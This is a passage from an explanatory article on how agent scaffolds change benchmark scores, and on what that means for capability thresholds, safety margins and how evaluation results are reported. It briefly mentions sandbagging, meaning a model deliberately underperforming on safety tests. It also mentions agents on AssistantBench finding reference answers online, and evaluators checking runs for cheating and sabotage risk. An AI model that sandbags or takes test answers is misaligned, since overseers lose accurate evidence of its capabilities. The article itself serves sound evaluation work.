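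Part of the 44-point gap comes from a fault in the set-up. In one task, CORE-Agent's links to the data led to a folder that didn't exist. GPT-5.4 searched the web for the paper's results and submitted a number from a different experiment. Opus 4.6 also found broken links in this task with CORE-Agent, but recreated them and got the right answer. Model and scaffold can therefore interact simply because one model repairs a fault that another does not.

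The scaffold also changed how the same model found its answers. In Claude Code, Opus 4.6 took 41% of its answers from the text output of the unmodified code and 3% from finished charts. In CORE-Agent, it took 21% from text output and 31% from charts. GPT-5.4 relied on charts in 1% of its Codex CLI runs and 56% of its CORE-Agent runs. Answers read from a chart were correct 93% of the time when the paper's code had run cleanly, and 47% of the time when the agent had abandoned the original code.

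Agents also differed in how they dealt with code that wouldn't run. Those that found the cause and fixed it directly succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 68% for those that wrote their own version from scratch. Some papers are harder to reproduce than others, so Nadgir and colleagues repeated the comparison on only the 26 tasks where agents had tried both methods. The results were nearly the same, at 96% for direct fixes and 68% for rewrites. Agents in Codex CLI used direct fixes 82% of the time, compared with 49% in CORE-Agent.

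These figures don't prove that rewriting is the worse method, because an agent may start a rewrite only after its repairs have failed, when the run is already going badly. A scaffold with an instruction never to rewrite might therefore gain much less than 28 points on those runs.

Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% in both OpenCode and CORE-Agent, but it solved 12 of the 39 tasks in only one of the two scaffolds. Nadgir and colleagues take this as evidence that scaffolds alter which tasks a model can solve. Chance could produce the same pattern, because a model that failed seven tasks at random in each scaffold would get different results on 11 or 12 tasks on average. Repeating both runs would show how much of the disagreement is noise.

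### Eight sciences and two simple loops

The scaffold seems to make almost no difference in Corral, a set of eight simulated scientific environments. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 25,000 runs there, using three models in two scaffolds. Some tasks have a known procedure, such as setting up a molecular simulation. Others, such as identifying the ions in a solution from a limited amount of sample, require the agent to form and test hypotheses.

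The researchers estimated each model's reasoning ability and knowledge in each field from separate quiz questions. They then fitted a statistical model to predict whether a run succeeds. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance, the environment and the scope of the task for 30.1%, and the scaffold for 1.5%. The paper's abstract gives 41.4% as the language model's entire share, but that figure covers only estimated reasoning ability.

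Both scaffolds are plain general loops, one using ReAct and the other using the structured tool requests that modern models produce. The three models differed much more, and included GPT-4o, from 2024, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, from late 2025. As with Model C above, a wide spread of models lowers the scaffold's share. The 1.5% is good evidence that the choice between these two loops matters little, but it can't support the paper's broader conclusion that scaffold engineering alone won't fix the agents' reasoning.

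A further experiment supports that conclusion somewhat better. Ríos-García and colleagues copied steps from earlier successful runs into the prompt of a new run. On tasks with a known procedure, such as predicting a material's properties with machine learning, one or two steps were enough to improve results. On the hypothesis-driven tasks, agents improved only when the prompt contained a nearly complete solution. Better hints in the prompt may therefore do little for such tasks. The study didn't include a search system, so it can't show whether one would help more.

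### Where the scaffold seems to matter most

The largest effects come from tests of software engineering rather than research. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analysed the public leaderboard of SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software bugs. Among models listed with at least two scaffolds, the median gap between a model's best and worst scaffold was 15.6 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores with nine scaffolds span 29.8 points. When the scaffold stayed the same and the model changed, the median gap was 12.0 points.

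Only 61 of this leaderboard's 134 entries name their model in a usable form, and those entries cover 55 of the 1,020 possible pairs of scaffold and model. Nobody planned the leaderboard as an experiment, so each team chose its own model, tuned its scaffold to that model and put in as much work as it liked. A difference in scores between two scaffolds may therefore come from the teams' effort rather than the scaffolds.

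Some of the range comes from random variation rather than the choice of scaffold. In five cases a team submitted the same model and scaffold more than once, and those scores differed by a median of 5.4 points. The more entries a model has, the further apart its best and worst scores will be by chance. Random variation of that size would spread nine entries over roughly 15 points, about half of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's range.

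The researchers also fitted a formula without any interaction, in which each scaffold and each model adds a fixed number of points, to the scores of 20 pairs drawn from ten scaffolds and seven models. It accounted for 98.9% of the variance. This is weak evidence that the effects of model and scaffold simply add up, because the formula has 16 free parameters (one for the overall level, nine for the scaffolds and six for the models) and only 20 scores to fit. It would account for about 79% of the variance in purely random scores, and it leaves only four degrees of freedom for detecting an interaction.

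Other tests in the same paper did find interactions. In six of nine cases where two scaffolds had each been run with the same two models, the gap between the scaffolds differed significantly between the models. For instance, the scaffolds Agentless and EPAM AI/Run rank in one order with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and in the opposite order with GPT-4o. The size of that reversal is uncertain because EPAM submitted three entries with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which solved 198, 277 and 314 bugs. Liu and colleagues averaged the three, and they warn against reading any of these results as causal.

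*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* reports a comparison with hypotheses fixed in advance. GAIA's questions are written for general assistants and can require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Each of five models ran in three scaffolds: a plain ReAct loop, one that writes a plan before acting, and one that divides the work between a planner, an actor and a rater. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 answered 84% correctly in the three-role scaffold and 56% in ReAct, a gap of 28 points. GPT-5.5's scores differed by only 6 points.

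Opus's 28-point gap excludes runs that crashed because Anthropic's service returned a value the software couldn't read. Most of these crashes happened in the two more elaborate scaffolds. If the crashed runs count as wrong answers, the gap shrinks to 14 points. Counting them that way penalises a scaffold for a fault it didn't cause, but excluding them may remove some of the harder questions, so the true gap could well lie between 14 and 28 points.

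The scaffolds also had different tools. ReAct had a web browser, while the two more elaborate scaffolds had a web search tool and a text editor. In the study's statistical model, those two raised Opus's odds of a correct answer over ReAct by nearly the same factor, 3.3 and 3.6. Because they share tools but organise the work differently, the tools may explain much of their advantage over ReAct. The benefits of planning also varied with the model. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest model in the study, writing a plan first gave the worst results on the easier questions, with only 23% correct.

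### Ten models in seven scaffolds

Harness-Bench fills in every pair. Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Bench*, ran ten models in seven general scaffolds on 274 office tasks, such as cleaning sales data or reviewing expenses against a policy. A program scores the finished files and gives partial credit. The average scores for five of the models show the range of results:

| Scaffold | GPT-5.6 Sol | GLM-5.3 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Kimi-K3 | Qwen3.8-27B |
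|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 71.6 | 68.7 | 68.7 | 60.0 | 61.7 |
| Codex | 69.8 | 68.6 | 69.5 | 65.1 | 62.4 |
| OpenCode | 71.0 | 70.3 | 69.0 | 69.5 | 65.1 |
| OpenClaw | 73.1 | 67.4 | 64.3 | 67.3 | 58.3 |
| Hermes | 71.2 | 66.3 | 67.3 | 68.2 | 61.8 |
| Goose | 71.5 | 68.0 | 66.0 | 67.0 | 25.9 |
| Nanobot | 66.5 | 61.8 | 64.9 | 65.2 | 34.3 |

The gap between the best and worst scaffolds was between 5.0 and 9.5 points for nine of the ten models, but 39.2 points for Qwen3.8-27B, a small model that people can run on their own hardware.

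The model accounts for about 51% of the variance across all 70 averages, the scaffold for 11%, and the interaction between them, which here includes noise, for 38%. Without Qwen, the shares are 71%, 11% and 17%. Qwen, one of ten models, is therefore responsible for more than half of the apparent interaction.

Qwen struggled in Goose partly because it repeatedly called a tool named "read" or "read_file", which Goose doesn't have. OpenCode has a "read" tool, and the researchers found no such failed calls there. Other models in Goose opened text files with shell commands. Qwen sometimes regained access to its files but still kept reconsidering details without writing the plan or the documents the task required.

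Six of the seven scaffolds came first with at least one model, so Yao and colleagues tested whether each model needs its own. They chose the best scaffold for each model on some of the tasks and tested those choices on the others. Compared with using one scaffold for every model, this changed the average score by no more than 0.14 points, evidently because the differences among the top scaffolds were too small or too unstable to exploit. Matching did raise the share of tasks completed without any fault by about 2.6 points.

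Costs varied more than scores. With GPT-5.6 Sol, Nanobot used more than five times as many tokens as OpenClaw and cost three times as much, but scored 6.6 points lower. One possible reason for the extra token use appears in the logs of Nanobot runs with another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In some of the runs, the scaffold shortened the conversation so early that it removed a tool's output before the model had processed it, so the model had to fetch the same material again.

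### Speeding up slow software

On a harder engineering task, three scaffolds made no clear difference. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization*, took web applications made up of many small services and deliberately slowed them down. The agent has two hours to restore the speed, and its score is the percentage of the added delay that it removes. Every pair of model and scaffold attempted all 65 tasks three times:

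| Scaffold | GLM-5.2 | Qwen3.7-Max | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 42.0 | 39.2 | 29.8 |
| OpenCode | 40.2 | 31.8 | 29.4 |
| Claude Code | 38.3 | 39.4 | 23.4 |

Averaged over the models, the scaffolds' scores differed by 0.1 to 3.3 points, and none of these differences was statistically significant. GLM-5.2 beat DeepSeek-V4-Pro by 12.7 points, a statistically significant difference. The researchers point out that their results don't prove the scaffolds equal. OpenHands led OpenCode by 3.2 points with a p-value of 0.139, which corresponds to a 95% confidence interval from about −1 to 7.5 points, so OpenHands could have a real advantage of several points.

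The averages also hide scaffold differences that partly cancel out across models. Claude Code was the best scaffold for Qwen and the worst for DeepSeek. Within individual models, the best and worst scaffolds were 3.7, 7.6 and 6.4 points apart, close to the usual range in Harness-Bench. The two studies may therefore have measured effects of similar size, even though one reports no significant difference and the other a substantial one.

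Adding a tool raised the score more than switching scaffolds did. Almost half of the failed runs made correct changes that didn't affect speed, because the agent had changed the wrong part of the program. One agent read the code responsible for most of the delay and decided that it took little time to run. When the researchers gave Qwen in Claude Code a profiling tool, which measures where a running program spends its time, the score rose from 39.4 to 47.7. Only one run used the tool, but the three runs without it all scored between 37.9 and 40.2. The agents could already run the test workload themselves, though their instructions didn't tell them to measure anything.

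### Do two scaffolds rank models the same way?

Someone choosing between models may not care if a scaffold lowers every score by ten points, as long as the order stays the same. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* measures this with inter-scaffold reliability, which runs from 0 (two scaffolds give unrelated rankings) to 1 (they agree completely). For a benchmark with n tasks, it is

(M + MT/n) / (M + MT/n + MS + E/n)

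M is the variance from lasting differences between models, and MT is the variance from different models suiting different tasks. Both stay the same when only the scaffold changes. MS is the variance from the interaction between model and scaffold, and E is the remaining variance, including noise. The scaffold's average effect doesn't appear because it shifts every model's score equally.

With a very large number of tasks, the formula reduces to M / (M + MS). If the models' lasting differences have a standard deviation of 10 points and the interaction has a standard deviation of 5, the reliability is 100/125, or 0.8. If the same scaffolds are used on models whose lasting differences have a standard deviation of only 3 points, it drops to 9/34, or about 0.26. Scaffolds that agree well about a mixed group of models can therefore disagree about the top models if those are close together.

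Across nine benchmarks, the estimates range from 0.15 for Online-Mind2Web, which tests agents on websites, to 0.85 for the original CORE-Bench. The CORE-Bench estimate comes from 34 models of very different ability. Nadgir and colleagues compared three strong models, on corrected tasks and in partly different scaffolds, so the reversals they found don't necessarily contradict it.

The estimates are also imprecise. The 95% interval runs from 0.004 to 0.58 for Online-Mind2Web and from 0.63 to 0.95 for CORE-Bench. Each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds, and many model-scaffold pairs were never tested. On USACO, a set of programming-contest problems, 13 models and two scaffolds produced 14 pairs, so only one model ran in both scaffolds. With data this sparse, the estimated interaction depends heavily on the assumptions of the statistical model.

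Adding tasks would improve the reliability of the benchmarks' model rankings less than adding scaffolds would. Even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise it by at most 0.10, because the model–scaffold interaction would remain.

### Why the results differ

The biggest gaps between scaffolds usually appear where a fault stopped the model from working properly. GPT-5.4 had broken data links in CORE-Agent, Qwen tried to call a tool that didn't exist in Goose, and some agents running in OpenCode on PostTrainBench ended with no model to submit. A competent engineer could probably fix most of these faults in a day. Where models could finish their work in every scaffold, the gaps were mostly below ten points.

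The apparent size of a scaffold effect also depends on how researchers summarise it. The difference between the best and worst of nine scaffolds will be larger than the average difference between two, even if the scaffolds are equally varied. The scaffold's share of variance can shrink because the models are further apart. The 1.5% in Corral, the 15.6 points on SWE-bench and the 28 points on GAIA are different quantities, so ranking them by size would be a mistake.

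The scaffolds also differed much more in some comparisons than in others. Corral's two loops had nearly the same abilities, the GAIA scaffolds had different tools, and the SWE-bench entries include years of work by competing teams. The profiling tool suggests that a scaffold helps most when it supplies something the model needs and wouldn't otherwise use. If so, swapping one good general scaffold for another should change little.

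The planned comparisons here help someone choose between general agents such as Codex and OpenCode. They also suggest that a compute-only test run in one sound general scaffold usually gives results within about ten points of the same test run in another. None of them included a search system such as AIDE, which doubled GPT-4o's medal rate on MLE-bench, so they don't show how much the same models would gain from one, or whether a stronger model would gain more than a weaker one.

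## Tests for automated AI research, where understating is the danger

A scaffold that lowers every model's score equally does little harm on a leaderboard, but it can do a lot of harm when a developer uses the score to decide whether a model needs stronger safeguards.

Some AI companies base such decisions on capability thresholds. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes one called AI R&D-4, which a model reaches when it can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. Anthropic must then have certain security measures in place and explain how it has dealt with the risk of the model pursuing the wrong goals. Models that can do AI research might speed up progress so much that existing methods of assessing risk no longer work.

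Suppose a threshold lies at 50% and a plain scaffold lowers every model's score by 15 points. Two models that could reach 60% and 40% then score 45% and 25%. The ranking is still right, but the better model scores below the threshold even though it is capable of exceeding it. A threshold test therefore has to estimate the highest score a model could reach with any scaffold people are likely to build.

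### The argument from later scaffolds

The case for strong elicitation in safety tests runs as follows:

1. A model's weights stay the same after its release.
2. Other people will build better scaffolds for it.
3. A test in a weak scaffold can therefore miss a threshold that the same weights will cross later.

Fixed weights matter less if the developer keeps control of them. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, point out that a company can monitor how customers use a hosted model and block risky improvements, so it has less need to anticipate all of them. Once the weights are published or stolen, the company can't do this, and outsiders can also train the model further. Monitoring customers also doesn't cover the developer's own staff, who are probably best placed to automate AI research.

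Better scaffolds may also arrive too late to matter. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates that the time horizon of leading models has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. If someone takes a year to build a scaffold that doubles an old model's horizon, newer models will already be well past that level in a plain scaffold. But the new scaffold may improve the newer models too, so tests in a plain scaffold may understate what each new release can do.

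A more basic objection is that nobody can test every possible scaffold, and a scaffold could even contain the finished solution. Evaluators therefore can't confirm that no scaffold could take a model past a threshold. They need a narrower claim, such as that no skilled team could get the model past the threshold within three months and a stated budget.

Even that narrower claim is hard to test well. If a team spends three months improving its scaffold on the test's own tasks, some of the gain in score won't carry over to other work. Strong elicitation can therefore make an estimate too high unless the team tunes the scaffold on separate practice tasks, as METR's guidelines recommend.

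### Early estimates of the gap

Davidson and colleagues tried to measure improvements to finished models on a single scale. They looked at tools, prompts, scaffolds, ways of choosing among several solutions, and better data for fine-tuning. For each one, they asked how much more computing the original training would have needed to produce the same improvement. If a model trained with compute C performs as well with the improvement as a model trained with compute C′ does without it, the compute-equivalent gain is

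C′ / C

Most of the improvements studied had a gain of more than 5, and some more than 20. In one case, a model with 6 billion parameters wrote 100 solutions to each maths problem and a trained verifier picked the best. This combination beat a model with 175 billion parameters without a verifier, a gain of more than 26. Where an improvement required fine-tuning, this typically cost less than 1% of the original training cost.

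These figures are old, and only one, for LATS, concerns an agent. LATS searches over candidate programs and reflects on its attempts. It had a gain of more than 10 on short coding problems, at about 80 times the cost of a single answer. This measure suits agents poorly because a model without a scaffold can't run code or browse the web, however much training it has had. Davidson and colleagues took their numbers from other researchers' papers, and warn that researchers may choose tests that exaggerate the benefits of their methods.

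In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) made separate forecasts for weak and strong elicitation. Their plain agent had two command shells, a file editor and a limit of 50 messages. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it solved about 33% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, while the best public scaffold with the same model solved 62.2%.

Pimpale and colleagues predicted each leading model's general ability from its release date, and its benchmark score from that ability. For January 2026, they forecast a score on SWE-bench Verified of 54% with weak elicitation and 87% with strong elicitation. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, the forecasts were 55% and 66%. They think the gap on Cybench is smaller because people had put far less work into that benchmark. A small gap may therefore only mean that few people have tried to raise scores through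 better elicitation. RE-Bench, the third benchmark in the study and the one that tests AI research, had no public results with strong elicitation.

### METR's scaffolds against Claude Code and Codex

METR's time horizons are a common measure of how close agents are to doing long research tasks. METR mostly measures them with its own general scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. Anthropic and OpenAI have put much more effort into Claude Code and Codex, and if agents did far better with those scaffolds, the published horizons would be too short.

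METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tests this. METR had already tested Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe. It then ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, giving each model the same token budget as before. It changed the companies' scaffolds only by adding messages showing the agent how many tokens it had left and automatic retries for timed-out requests. To check for technical faults, METR read transcripts from tasks where the new scaffold had done much worse. It also searched all the new runs for cheating.

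It then drew many random samples from the data and compared the horizons in each. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, which is almost even. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, which leans towards Triframe but is not statistically significant. The percentages measure how often one scaffold leads, not by how much, so they don't rule out a moderate gain.

A very large gain would probably have shown up, even though METR's estimates for single models are imprecise. According to a reply in the discussion of *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks. Two scaffolds tested on the same tasks share much of it. Earlier checks with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max also found no major improvement.

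Claude Code and Codex may be poor examples of what a later scaffold could achieve, since people mostly use them interactively. GPT-5 in Codex often ended its work by offering further help, even though no user was present. In one task that allowed only a few queries to an unknown function, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code repeatedly used up most of them by running a script that didn't print the answers. METR expects that small changes, such as a prompt not to give up early, could make both agents moderately better.

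The result is weak evidence against the argument from later scaffolds, because METR compared existing products and included no search system. Repeating the test with newer models would be harder, because METR notes that its suite has few tasks left that the latest models can't do. Two scaffolds that both solve nearly every task will score about the same even if one is much better.

### A kernel that ran 190 or 427 times faster

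Anthropic's card for Opus 4.6 contains a rare published case of a developer testing one model on an AI-research task in two scaffolds. The task was to make a kernel run faster. Anthropic estimated how long a human expert would need for various speedups, which gives a rough scale for the model's best results:

| Speedup | What it represents |
|---|---|
| 4× | about 1 hour of expert work |
| 190× | Opus 4.6, standard scaffold |
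| 200× | about 8 hours of expert work |
| 300× | about 40 hours of expert work |
| 427× | Opus 4.6, experimental scaffold |

The scaffold didn't change whether the model passed, because the model's average in the standard scaffold was already above the formal threshold of 100×. But it raised the estimate of how much expert work the model could replace from just under 8 hours to more than 40.

Both figures come from one task, and each is the best of several runs. Anthropic runs each of these tests 30 times, but the card doesn't report how many runs used the experimental scaffold or what that scaffold contains. Extra attempts or a scaffold designed for this kernel could explain part of the difference.

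Anthropic says the result suggests "some capability overhang constrained by current tooling", that is, ability the model has but existing scaffolds don't bring out. The company still judged that Opus 4.6 had not reached AI R&D-4, but called the case for that judgment more tenuous than for any earlier model.

In another task from the same suite, Opus 4.6 had to write a scaffold to help Claude Haiku 3, a much weaker model, with a text-based learning task. Its best score was 0.975, above the 0.9 threshold that Anthropic equates with about eight hours of human work. If models can build scaffolds for other models, scaffolds may improve faster than the past pace of human engineering suggests.

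Opus 4.6 passed so many of the automated tests that Anthropic could no longer use them to rule out AI R&D-4 and relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff instead. The survey asked whether the model was more than 50% likely to become a full replacement for an entry-level researcher with three months of better scaffolds and tools. This question allowed for later scaffolds, which a test score alone doesn't do.

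The card's summary reports that none of the 16 thought so, but the original answers were less clear. Eleven called it unlikely, three called it likely and two thought the model could already do the job. Anthropic contacted the last five, and each either had a different or easier threshold in mind or became more pessimistic on reflection. The card mentions no follow-up with the other eleven, some of whom might have moved the other way. Several respondents also thought the model had enough "raw power" for the job and mainly lacked context, tools and scaffolding, though they expected these problems to take significant effort to solve.

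Because the margin had become so unclear, Anthropic also prepared a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, as its policy would require for a model at AI R&D-4.

### What official rules require

The most detailed public requirements are in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Its safety chapter covers models that could cause large-scale harm, and it lists the ability to automate AI research as a possible source of risk. Companies that sign the Code promise to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation in their main safety tests. The Code names scaffolds, tools, computing at the time of use, prompts and fine-tuning as elicitation methods. Companies must keep the risk of underestimating a model low, along with the risk of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly.

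It also requires elicitation to at least match two things: first, what people who might misuse the model could manage, and second, the model's expected use, including equivalent scaffolds and tools. For automated AI research, the second standard is probably more demanding, since a developer's own researchers have better scaffolds and more computing power than most attackers. A test in a plain general agent would fall short if those researchers already ran the model in a search system.

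The Code requires enough computing power for long, parallel and repeated runs, and engineers who can fix bugs that artificially lower scores. It suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. That is enough time to find a broken tool or an agent that stops early, but outsiders can keep improving scaffolds as long as people use the model.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies may instead show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act's rules for these models took effect in August 2025, with enforcement by the Commission due to begin a year later.

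Companies' own safety frameworks set less detailed standards. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) lists the versions in force in late 2025. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2, evaluators had to consider what realistic attackers could gain from scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting, and forecast informally how much further elicitation might improve the results before the next full round of tests. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework called for the best scaffolds available at the time and treated the result as a lower bound. In its Frontier Safety Framework 3.0, Google DeepMind aimed to give models suitable scaffolding so that its tests would also cover the systems people were likely to build with them.

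Anthropic has since replaced its policy with version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, according to its page *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (April 2026). The tests of Opus 4.6 took place under the older policy.

### How large a safety margin should be

Even the best scaffold available today may be worse than next year's. A safety margin allows for this by triggering safeguards before the measured score reaches the threshold. The European Commission's Code requires a margin that accounts for both weak elicitation and improvements after the test. The Code doesn't specify how large the margin should be, so each company must choose a size and justify it.

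For a measure such as the time horizon, the simplest margin is a multiplier. If x is the measured horizon, g the factor by which later scaffolds might lengthen it and T the threshold, the developer acts when

g × x ≥ T

METR estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. Suppose the threshold were 10 hours and the allowance a factor of two. Doubling the central estimate gives 5 hours 24 minutes, well below the threshold, but doubling the top of the range gives 11 hours 40 minutes, which is above it. An evaluator therefore has to decide whether the allowance covers only later scaffolds or also the uncertainty of the measurement.

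An evaluator can use past gaps to justify a value for g, by running last year's model in this year's best scaffold on new tasks and measuring how far the old score fell short. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rise from 33% to 62.2% on SWE-bench Verified is a rough example, though it probably overstates the gap because teams had tuned their scaffolds to that benchmark.

For percentage scores, the allowance should multiply the odds of success rather than add a fixed number of points. Adding Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 29 points to a score of 80% would give an impossible 109%. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The better scaffold multiplied Claude 3.5 Sonnet's odds by about 3.3, and the same factor would raise a score of 80% to about 93%.

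Past gaps vary widely. METR found no clear gain from changing general scaffolds. In PostTrainBench, specialised scaffolds improved working agents about as much as one new model release did, so an evaluator could assume that each model performs as well as its successor. On Anthropic's kernel task, the estimate of expert time grew more than fivefold, so a twofold allowance would have been too small. A test designed for equal conditions can also leave a gap of more than 35 points, as GPT-6 Astra's two official scores on ARC-AGI-3 show. An allowance based on similar tasks and kinds of scaffold is therefore easier to defend than one general figure.

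A larger margin brings in safeguards earlier, perhaps before a model needs them. At one doubling every 131 days, a factor of two brings them forward by a little over four months and a factor of five by about ten months. Whether that is worth it depends on how burdensome the safeguards are and how bad a missed threshold would be. Better security could be worth adding four months early, but a company that has to delay a release for ten months will want stronger evidence.

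Evaluators can also build the margin into the rule for passing a test. Davidson and colleagues describe a 2023 policy under which Anthropic counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in 10% of its attempts, and a threshold as reached if the model passed half the tasks. The low pass rate allows for search systems, which can often solve such a task by making many attempts. Evaluators get no warning from the rule if a scaffold stops the model from succeeding at all, as probably happened in many of GLM-4.7's PostTrainBench runs in OpenCode.

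No margin helps once a model passes nearly every task, because the test no longer gives an upper limit on what the model can do. Evaluators then need harder tasks or, as in Anthropic's survey, the judgement of people who work with the model.

The margin has to last until the developer can test the model again and restrict it if necessary. The Code requires lighter tests throughout a model's life, for example on set dates or when the computing or tools available to the model change. A developer that repeats its tests every three months with the newest scaffolds, and can still restrict the model, needs to allow for only about three months of progress. If it publishes the weights, it can't restrict the model later, so the margin has to cover every scaffold people build for as long as they use the model.

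## How to report a result so that model and scaffold can be told apart

An evaluator can base a safety margin on past gaps only if published results include which scaffold produced each score, what the run cost and which tasks the developers tuned the scaffold on. Most results include only some of this information. Some researchers want every agent to run on shared infrastructure with public logs, and some want one standard scaffold for comparing models. Others would let scaffolds vary as long as each score comes with a full description.

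### Shared infrastructure and public logs

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) reports 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks of coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The researchers' software runs agents on hundreds of virtual machines and records every model call and its cost. The runs cost about $40,000 in total, and the researchers published all the logs.

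They also had a language model search some of the logs, and found faults that don't show up in a score. One scaffold for TAU-bench, a customer-service test, had real test examples in its prompt. The researchers noticed only after paying for the runs, and dropped that scaffold from the results. In eight cases on AssistantBench, a set of web tasks, agents found the reference answers online. On three benchmarks, agents ran into a fault in the scaffold or the test environment, such as a crashing browser, in about 40% of failed tasks. Some of those runs would have failed anyway, but the score doesn't show how many.

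Recording costs also helps, but costs alone don't separate the model's effect from the scaffold's. On a test of website use, Claude Sonnet 4 cost $1,577 in a scaffold called Browser-Use, while GPT-5 cost $171 in one called SeeAct, and their accuracies were within two points of each other. Kapoor and colleagues attribute the ninefold gap in cost to the scaffold, but the models also differed.

Shared infrastructure alone doesn't separate a model's contribution from its scaffold's. Six of the nine benchmarks used only one scaffold each. On CORE-Bench and a small version of SWE-bench Verified, each model ran in both a specialised scaffold made for the benchmark and a general one. The specialised scaffold did better in 20 of 24 comparisons.

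### One standard scaffold for every model

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation*, argue that anyone comparing models should run them all in one fixed scaffold. Each benchmark would still supply its own tasks, tools and environment, but the scaffold would handle prompts, memory and tool requests the same way for every model and benchmark. The scaffold would have a version number, and nobody would compare scores across versions. Companies could still design products such as Claude Code however they liked, because testing a product is separate from comparing models.

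Small details of a scaffold can affect a score. If a model misplaces a comma in a tool request, a strict scaffold rejects the request, while a lenient one repairs it. Together, these details can have a large effect. Epoch AI reports that switching scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified changed scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model.

A standard scaffold can still favour some models. Companies train their models on particular tools and message formats, so a model has an advantage if the standard uses similar ones. Zhu and colleagues accept this as a reason not to use Claude Code or Codex as the standard, since each is tuned to its maker's models. They compare their neutral scaffold to a wind tunnel, which keeps the airflow constant so that engineers can compare wings. The analogy is imperfect because developers train models for particular scaffolds,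 which would be like designing a wing for one tunnel.

The interface for calling a model can matter as much as the scaffold. Epoch AI cites the company MiniMax, which reported a 23-point difference on TAU-bench between its own interface and the standard OpenAI-style one. A scaffold that called every model through the standard interface would treat them all alike but could still badly understate the capability of MiniMax's model.

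Zhu and colleagues recommend smolagents, an open-source library, as the reference scaffold. Kapoor and colleagues built their general scaffold on it, and some models did very badly with that scaffold. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, by Zhang and colleagues, reports that on the leaderboard GPT-5 solved 46% of the small SWE-bench set in a specialised scaffold and 12% in the general one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 68% to 34%, and o4-mini lost nearly 48 percentage points. The losses differ between models, so the choice of scaffold could change a ranking, and 12% is a poor estimate of what GPT-5 can do.

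It is better to test each model both in a shared scaffold and in its maker's own scaffold, and to label both scores, as ARC Prize now does. If both sets of scores rank the models in the same order, a claim about the models is much safer. If the rankings differ, that difference is part of the result to report.

### A disclosure form and a small grid

Zhang and colleagues accept a standard scaffold as one valid design, but they want a full description of the scaffold with every score. Their form has seven parts:

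- where the agent runs, and its limits on time and steps
- its tools and error messages
- what enters the context, and how the scaffold shortens it
- the rules for retrying, delegating and stopping
- the logs it keeps
- the checks on its output
- its permissions

They also ask for a grid of at least two models in two scaffolds, with everything else the same. Their own grid has three of each, on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified with two runs per task:

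| Scaffold | GLM-5.1 | GPT-5.4 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 52.5 | 55.0 | 52.0 |
| Improved | 56.5 | 58.5 | 59.0 |
| Full | 65.5 | 63.5 | 60.5 |

On average, the variance between scaffolds for a given model was 7.8 times the variance between models in a given scaffold. That ratio depends heavily on which models and scaffolds were tested. The researchers picked three models with nearly equal scores on a public coding leaderboard, which keeps the variance between models small. The minimal scaffold was deliberately crude and didn't retry failed tool calls. Without that scaffold, the ratio drops to about 3.3.

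The order of two models reversed in six of nine possible comparisons. Two of those reversals depend on Kimi K2.6's half-point lead over GPT-5.4 in the improved scaffold, a difference of one attempt out of 200.

The whole grid cost $216 in model calls. A similar grid on PostTrainBench would cost far more, because Rank and colleagues put the GPU cost of one pass through all 28 tasks at up to $840. Two models in two scaffolds with three repeats would take 12 passes, or up to about $10,000 before any model calls. Developers could cut the GPU cost to a quarter by using only one of the four base models.

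The form describes the software well, but it has no fields for which tasks the developers tuned the software on or what expert knowledge they put into it. It also leaves out how much was spent on each run, how many complete attempts the agent made and how it chose between them.

### Hardware limits

Two teams can use the same model and scaffold and still get different scores. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes a test on Terminal-Bench 2.0 in which only the limits on memory and processing power changed. The strictest of six settings stopped a task as soon as it exceeded the recommended resources. With no limits, the most generous setting, the success rate was 6 percentage points higher.

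Fewer crashes explain only part of this. When the limit rose to three times the recommended amount, infrastructure failures fell from 5.8% to 2.1% of tasks, but the success rate didn't change significantly, because most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. Above that level, these failures fell by another 1.6 points while the success rate rose by almost 4 points, because agents could use approaches that need a lot of memory. On one statistics task, some models begin by installing large software packages and run out of memory before writing any code, while others write the mathematics themselves and need much less memory.

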